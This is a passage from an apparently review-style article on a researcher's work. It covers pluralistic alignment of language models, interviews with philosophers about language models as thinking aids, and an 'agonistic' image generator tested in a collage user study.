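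The direction is consistent, but the base models didn't match people closely either. They were all at least 0.36 from American respondents, while Japanese and American respondents were only 0.26 apart. A model can also do well on this measure by spreading its answers evenly. In the 60/40 example, a model that answered at random would be only 0.09 from people, much closer than the 95/5 model, even though its answers would reflect nothing about their opinions. Sorensen and colleagues found that alignment made answers less spread out, and they call for more work on how this affects the result.

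### What later studies found

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) give a more favourable account of the lost variety. They put 434 controversial questions to Llama 2, sampled five answers per question, and had GPT-4 classify each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly said yes or no. The aligned model gave many more "both" answers, and its five answers to a question agreed with one another more often. Its answers were also about eleven times as long. So distributional pluralism fell while Overton pluralism rose. Most of the content that the aligned model left out was content that GPT-4 rated as unhelpful.

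This is good evidence that fewer distinct answers need not mean fewer viewpoints. But Overton pluralism requires presenting every reasonable position and no unreasonable ones, so presenting two sides is a weak test of it. For example, one question asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and answering "both" would be false balance.

The finding also doesn't settle whether models are steerable. In *Spectrum Tuning*, a paper Ye did not co-author, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can adapt to examples such as one person's earlier survey answers. Ordinary instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only 7. Much of the damage was overconfidence. When Google's Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised the loss, which heavily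 penalises confident mistakes, from 1.50 to 4.10.

Their alternative, also called Spectrum Tuning, trains a base model on descriptions of a task, each followed by many answers from the same source in random order. The model predicts the first answer from the description alone, so it does best by spreading probability across all plausible answers. It can then adjust its predictions for later answers based on the earlier ones. On multiple-choice tasks from datasets not used in training, the method had a lower loss than the base model in 14 of 15 comparisons, though its accuracy was usually about the same. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems.

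Sorensen's doctoral dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), bases its second chapter on the Roadmap and lists Ye among the Roadmap's co-authors. Sorensen credits the group with coining the term "pluralistic alignment". He acknowledges that Spectrum Tuning isn't optimised for chat and would need more safeguards, since the tuned models try to follow any description. He also calls Overton pluralism the least explored of the three kinds, because testing it usually requires new human judgements, while tests of the other two can reuse existing surveys.

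That gap remained in October 2026. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people for comparison. Only four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of the four looked at countries or subgroups separately.

Wu and Bodhwani keep the Roadmap's three kinds of pluralism but also ask whose preferences count. To show why this matters, they give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps these figures matches the overall 50% exactly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. The Roadmap's comparison used whole countries, so it could not detect such errors. Wu and Bodhwani also ask researchers to state the logarithm base and whether they report the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root,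 the distance. In the 95/5 example, base-2 logarithms give a divergence of 0.14 and a distance of 0.37, while natural logarithms give a distance of 0.31.

### Who decides what counts as pluralism?

Even if a model passed all these tests, it would still be unclear who had the right to choose them. In an October 2024 talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh complained that many pluralist projects have no basis in any theory of value pluralism. Developers choose what counts as a value, whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts, and they rarely explain what makes those choices legitimate.

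In a workshop paper, *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls these first-order choices. Second-order choices concern who has the authority to make the first-order ones, and by what process. A project that ignores the second level risks "pluralistic value-washing", where a superficial appeal to diversity hides an approach that serves one set of values. Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and proposes "value cards" that would record the choices behind each system.

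The Roadmap can reasonably be defended against part of this criticism. It cites philosophers of pluralism such as Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls, offers several definitions instead of one, and describes each as suited to different uses. It explicitly leaves open whom or what to align to. Its notation also makes some of the first-order choices easier to see, because anyone who applies it has to specify the reasonable answers, the permitted perspectives, the population or the jury.

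These papers cover authority in less detail. The Roadmap suggests finding the reasonable answers by polling people or through "some other top-down way of filtering", but doesn't specify who would run the poll or do the filtering. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) calls pluralism in a model's answers "outcome pluralism". It contrasts this with procedural pluralism, in which the people affected can influence or contest how developers frame the problem, including the categories they use. Even the jury benchmark falls short of procedural pluralism, because its jurors rate answers to questions that someone else chose.

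Commercial incentives may affect pluralism as much as theory does, and better definitions and training methods don't remove them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that companies deploying models at scale are rewarded for consistent behaviour, which tends to obscure disagreement unless institutions commit to preserving it.

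## AI as an aid to critical thinking, and the move to MIT, 2024-2026

In their research on pluralism, Ye and his co-authors considered whose views a language model should express. Ye then asked whether language models, which most people use to save effort, could make their users think harder.

### Interviews with philosophers

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models could help a person judge and rework an idea. Earlier research had mostly covered the stages before and after this, where a model suggests ideas or helps someone put a finished idea into words. Ye and his co-authors, who included the University of Washington philosopher Rose Novick, chose philosophers as their test case because questioning assumptions is part of a philosopher's work. The paper appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

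Ye interviewed all 21 philosophers himself. They came from 14 departments at doctoral universities in the United States, and each spoke to him online for 30 minutes to an hour. Five had used language models extensively, 12 had limited experience and four had little or none. Those with little or no experience tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a philosophical topic they chose.

He first asked how they work. Their ideas usually start with a puzzle that bothers them, often from a conversation or their reading. They then try the idea out on colleagues, who need to listen charitably but also push back, and they return to the texts with it in mind. A few argue both sides in their heads.

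None of the philosophers was convinced that current models could reliably help with this. Some found the models useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic, but they also called the models "bland" and "cowardly". Many of the complaints were about neutrality. The models presented every side placidly, avoided controversial issues and gave way as soon as anyone objected. Several philosophers had easily got a model to contradict itself. The popular chatbots also kept no memory between sessions.

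The other complaints were that the models were passive. A chatbot works best when the user brings a clear problem, but a philosopher often has only a sense that something is wrong. One interviewee said that a conversation with a model could only be like an interview, because the model never said it was puzzled or asked what the other person thought.

### Selfhood and initiative

Ye and colleagues turned the two groups of complaints into two scales for comparing thinking tools, selfhood and initiative. Selfhood is a tool's ability to hold persistent views and memories and judge consistently by them, changing its views only for a reason. Initiative is its ability to set and act on goals that may differ from the user's.

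| Tool | Selfhood | Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Other philosophers | High | Varies |
| Texts | Varies | High |
| Language models in 2024 | Low | Low |
| The Interlocutor | High | High |
| The Monitor | Low | High |
| The Respondent | High | Low |

The last three rows list roles a future model could play. To see how they differ, suppose a philosopher drafts the claim that a promise no longer binds her once the friend she made it to has died. An ordinary 2024 chatbot would probably have listed considerations on each side.

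A Respondent reacts to the user's ideas from a consistent set of beliefs, though it should be reasonably open to changing them. If it believes that people can wrong the dead, it might object that the user's reasoning would let an executor ignore a will. She might answer that we must follow wills for the sake of the living. The Respondent could accept this about wills and still think that she would be wronging her dead friend.

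A Monitor has no position to defend. It might point out that all her examples are promises between friends, ask why she chose them, and mention traditions in which people have strong duties to their ancestors. An Interlocutor has views and interests of its own. It might remember that she argued last month that gossip can harm people after their death, tell her that the two claims conflict, and want to discuss that before continuing with promises.

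Ye and colleagues also think a Respondent with unpleasant views can be useful, because a philosopher may need to narrow an argument that it readily accepts.

The model is useful for sorting tools, but it explains less than it seems to. Its scales come directly from the philosophers' complaints, so the low scores for language models only restate those complaints. Giving texts high initiative is also odd, since a book sets no goals and does nothing. Ye and colleagues mean that a text serves its author's intentions whatever the reader wants. But being independent of the user is different from being active, and the philosophers were complaining about inactivity when they said that language models never ask questions.

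The team also did not build any of the three tools, so the idea that philosophers would find them useful is still a guess. Some of the interviewees' reservations would apply to any tool, however good. Several valued working through a problem for its own sake, some felt that they had to make the important judgements themselves, and some enjoyed talking to people.

The sample also limits the findings, since philosophers enjoy being contradicted more than most people do, as one of them told Ye. Ye and colleagues accept that disagreement can be awkward in other settings. They think users should consent to it, and that passive, neutral models are still the right tools for many other tasks. The interviewees were also judging GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and Ye and colleagues didn't test whether the same philosophers would have liked GPT-4 more if it had been instructed to defend a position and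 ask questions.

### What has changed since GPT-4

The complaint that models start every conversation from nothing is now dated. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes products and research prototypes that store memories to tailor a model to its user. But memory alone doesn't give a tool selfhood, which requires it to have views and judge by them. A model that remembers a philosopher's opinions might even echo them more closely.

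Hahn, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty*, built image-generating agents that ask for clarification when a request is vague. The agents also show their guesses about what the user wants in a graph that the user can correct. The agents scored at least twice as high as standard image generation on an automated measure of how well a picture matches a description, and at least 90% of participants in the human studies found them helpful. These agents still have little initiative by Ye and colleagues' definition, though, because every question serves the user's goal. The same is true of an agent that works alone for hours on an assigned task.

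It is still unclear how regular use of AI affects people's thinking. Ziems and colleagues list over-reliance and the loss of skills among the key open questions about users. In design education, *Reflective AI* (van der Burg, de Boer and colleagues, 2026) takes a "slow technology" approach, which means designing for reflection instead of speed.

### An image generator that disagrees

For Hahn and colleagues, the image should match the user's intention. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Ye, Shaw and colleagues (2025) treat that intention as something the user might want to reconsider. Ye and Andrew Shaw contributed equally to the paper and wrote it with Krishna and Zhang. It appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

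Ye and colleagues were responding to a controversy from early 2024, when Google's Gemini added racial diversity to historical pictures and produced Nazi soldiers of colour. They think Google was tackling a real problem, since image models often stereotype people or leave minorities out, but was wrong to change users' requests without involving the users.

Their alternative draws on agonistic pluralism, a theory of democracy by the philosopher Chantal Mouffe. She holds that conflict over meaning and values is a permanent part of democratic life, and that politics should channel it rather than try to remove it. In her view, people need ways to challenge the dominant view, and they need to treat opponents as legitimate adversaries, fighting their ideas but accepting their right to defend them. An agonistic system therefore looks for the answers that people fight over, rather than laying out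 every reasonable answer as a model does under Overton pluralism.

The interface produces its competing interpretations in five steps. If the user types "Jesus", for example:

1. GPT-3.5 identifies the main subject, and the program searches Wikipedia for 50 related pages.
2. GPT-4o reads the titles and keeps the 40 most relevant pages, dropping the one on the footballer Gabriel Jesus.
3. The program divides each page's total number of edits by its number of different editors, and keeps the 20 pages with the highest scores.
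4. GPT-4o writes down five mental images of the subject that an average person might have.
5. For each page, GPT-4o picks four sections to read and describes the subject in a way that challenges those mental images. It adds a source and a justification of the form "you may assume X, but Y".

The user sees these descriptions as a list, each with a small sample picture. Clicking one shows its justification, and after three seconds the user can accept the interpretation, edit it and generate full images. One participant who chose Jesus as a subject accepted two interpretations, an olive-skinned Jewish man and a red-haired man from Islamic records, after reading the Wikipedia pages behind them.

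The third step is a rough test of controversy that divides a page's edits by its number of editors. A page with 3,000 edits scores 6 if 500 people made them and 2 if 1,500 did. The measure draws on an earlier finding that disputed pages have more edits but fewer editors, presumably because the same people keep returning to undo one another's changes. But a page that two enthusiasts have edited 100 times without any dispute scores 50, so a high score can be misleading.

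Ye and colleagues criticise top-down corrections like Gemini's, yet their own program also decides which disputes a user sees, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia has biases of its own. Unlike with Gemini's corrections, the user can read the reason for each suggestion and turn it down. A bigger gap between the theory and the interface is that Mouffe's adversaries are people who can answer back, while the program's user only reads short summaries by GPT-4o. Ye and colleagues suggest that later versions could represent the argument more explicitly.

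### The collage study

Twenty-nine students, 21 of them undergraduates, each spent about an hour making a collage of ten pictures of a subject such as "a gun owner" or "World War II". Every participant used all four interfaces:

- **Baseline:** generates four images from the user's prompt.
- **Diverse:** first has GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompt to specify people's descent and gender, following instructions that had reportedly leaked from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E.
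- **Reformulative:** suggests more detailed versions of the prompt, each with a sample picture.
- **Agonistic:** offers the competing interpretations from Wikipedia.

Participants made a first collage with the baseline, then tried to improve it with the other three interfaces in a random order, replacing one picture for each new one they added. They thought aloud as they worked. Ye and Shaw used the recordings to sort each added image by how it affected the participant's intention. An image could match what the participant had wanted all along, remind them of something they had forgotten, expand their intention to another valid interpretation, or challenge it by exposing a mistake or otherwise changing it significantly. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much each interface had made them rethink their mental picture.

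| Interface | No change | Reminder | Expansion | Challenge | Rethinking (1-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Diverse | 95% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Reformulative | 90% | 4% | 6% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Agonistic | 67% | 11% | 19% | 4% | 3.0 |

The agonistic interface clearly did best on both measures, but the effect was modest in absolute terms. Participants added an average of 3.1 images with it, or about 90 in all. About 30 of those came with some change of intention, or about one per participant, and only three or four were challenges. On the rating scale, 3 meant "somewhat".

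One challenge came from a participant who had pictured white men around a table signing the Declaration of Independence. The interface drew on Haiti's declaration, among other sources, and the participant realised that many countries have their own. A less charitable reading is that the interface had switched away from the event the participant had in mind.

The diverse interface largely failed at its aim. Participants gave diversity as a reason for 24% of the images they added with it, compared with 26% for the baseline and 45% for the agonistic interface. They also felt less in control of it than of any other interface. Many rejected its pictures as inaccurate. One said the people in its pictures of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked modern and out of place. Another participant, working on the women's suffrage movement, had hesitated to include women of colour because many American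 suffrage leaders were racist. The agonistic interface described Black women who led their own suffrage organisations, and the participant changed their mind.

Context did not always persuade participants. One who was making a collage of "an Arab person" first welcomed a picture of a Sudanese Arab as showing an identity the collage lacked, then left it out because it felt unfamiliar. Ye and colleagues conclude that designers should consider what users find familiar, as well as accuracy and diversity.

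### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison with the baseline is weak. Everyone used the baseline first, to fill an empty collage, so they naturally began with the pictures they already had in mind. Almost any tool used after it would have had a better chance of changing their intentions.

The comparison with the reformulative interface is much fairer. Its place in the order varied and, like the agonistic interface, it gave people text, sample pictures and a chance to edit. The order of the later interfaces seems to have had little effect on the agonistic interface's score for rethinking, which was 3.07 among people who used it before the diverse interface and 2.87 among those who used it after. However, the agonistic interface, unlike the reformulative one, made people wait before accepting a suggestion, which may account for some of the difference between them.

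The measure is also somewhat circular. The program instructs GPT-4o to contradict common mental images, so any suggestion a participant accepts is likely to be new to them, while the reformulative interface mostly adds detail to what the user typed. The results show that people will accept unexpected suggestions when they come with a reason, but they don't show that people reasoned better afterwards.

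Ye and Shaw designed the interfaces, ran the sessions and coded the recordings themselves. They checked their agreement on three interviews using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The overall figure they report, 0.67, covers only the codes for why people added an image. For the codes in the table above, kappa was 0.64 for no change, 0.65 for expansion and 0 for reminders. It was 1 for challenges, but the three interviews contained only one challenge.

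They then reviewed every image with a changed intention together, and they argue that this makes their count of reflection conservative, since they may have missed cases but are unlikely to have invented any. That may be true of the total, but coders who expected more reflection from one interface could have looked harder for it there, which would distort the difference between interfaces.

All the participants were students at one American university. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the students might have been responding to novelty or trying to please the interviewers. Every measure was taken within the same hour, so nobody knows whether a participant who rethought "a gun owner" still saw gun owners differently a week later.

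### From Washington to MIT

Around the time of his graduation in 2025, Ye won a Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowship for graduate study. According to the fellowship's profile of him, he planned to do a PhD in computer science at MIT and wanted to develop uses of computing, especially AI, in the "textual social sciences", including philosophy, history and literature.

The philosopher interviews and the agonistic interface fit two questions that Ye had set out on his homepage by spring 2024. The interviews fit the first, which was how to design "non-human intelligences" that help people do philosophy and address problems about philosophy itself. The interface, which is software based on a political theory, fits the second, which was how philosophy could improve AI and the ways people interact with it.

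The fellowship's profile does not name an adviser. The latest dated record of his research is the FAccT paper of June 2025, which still lists him at the University of Washington.
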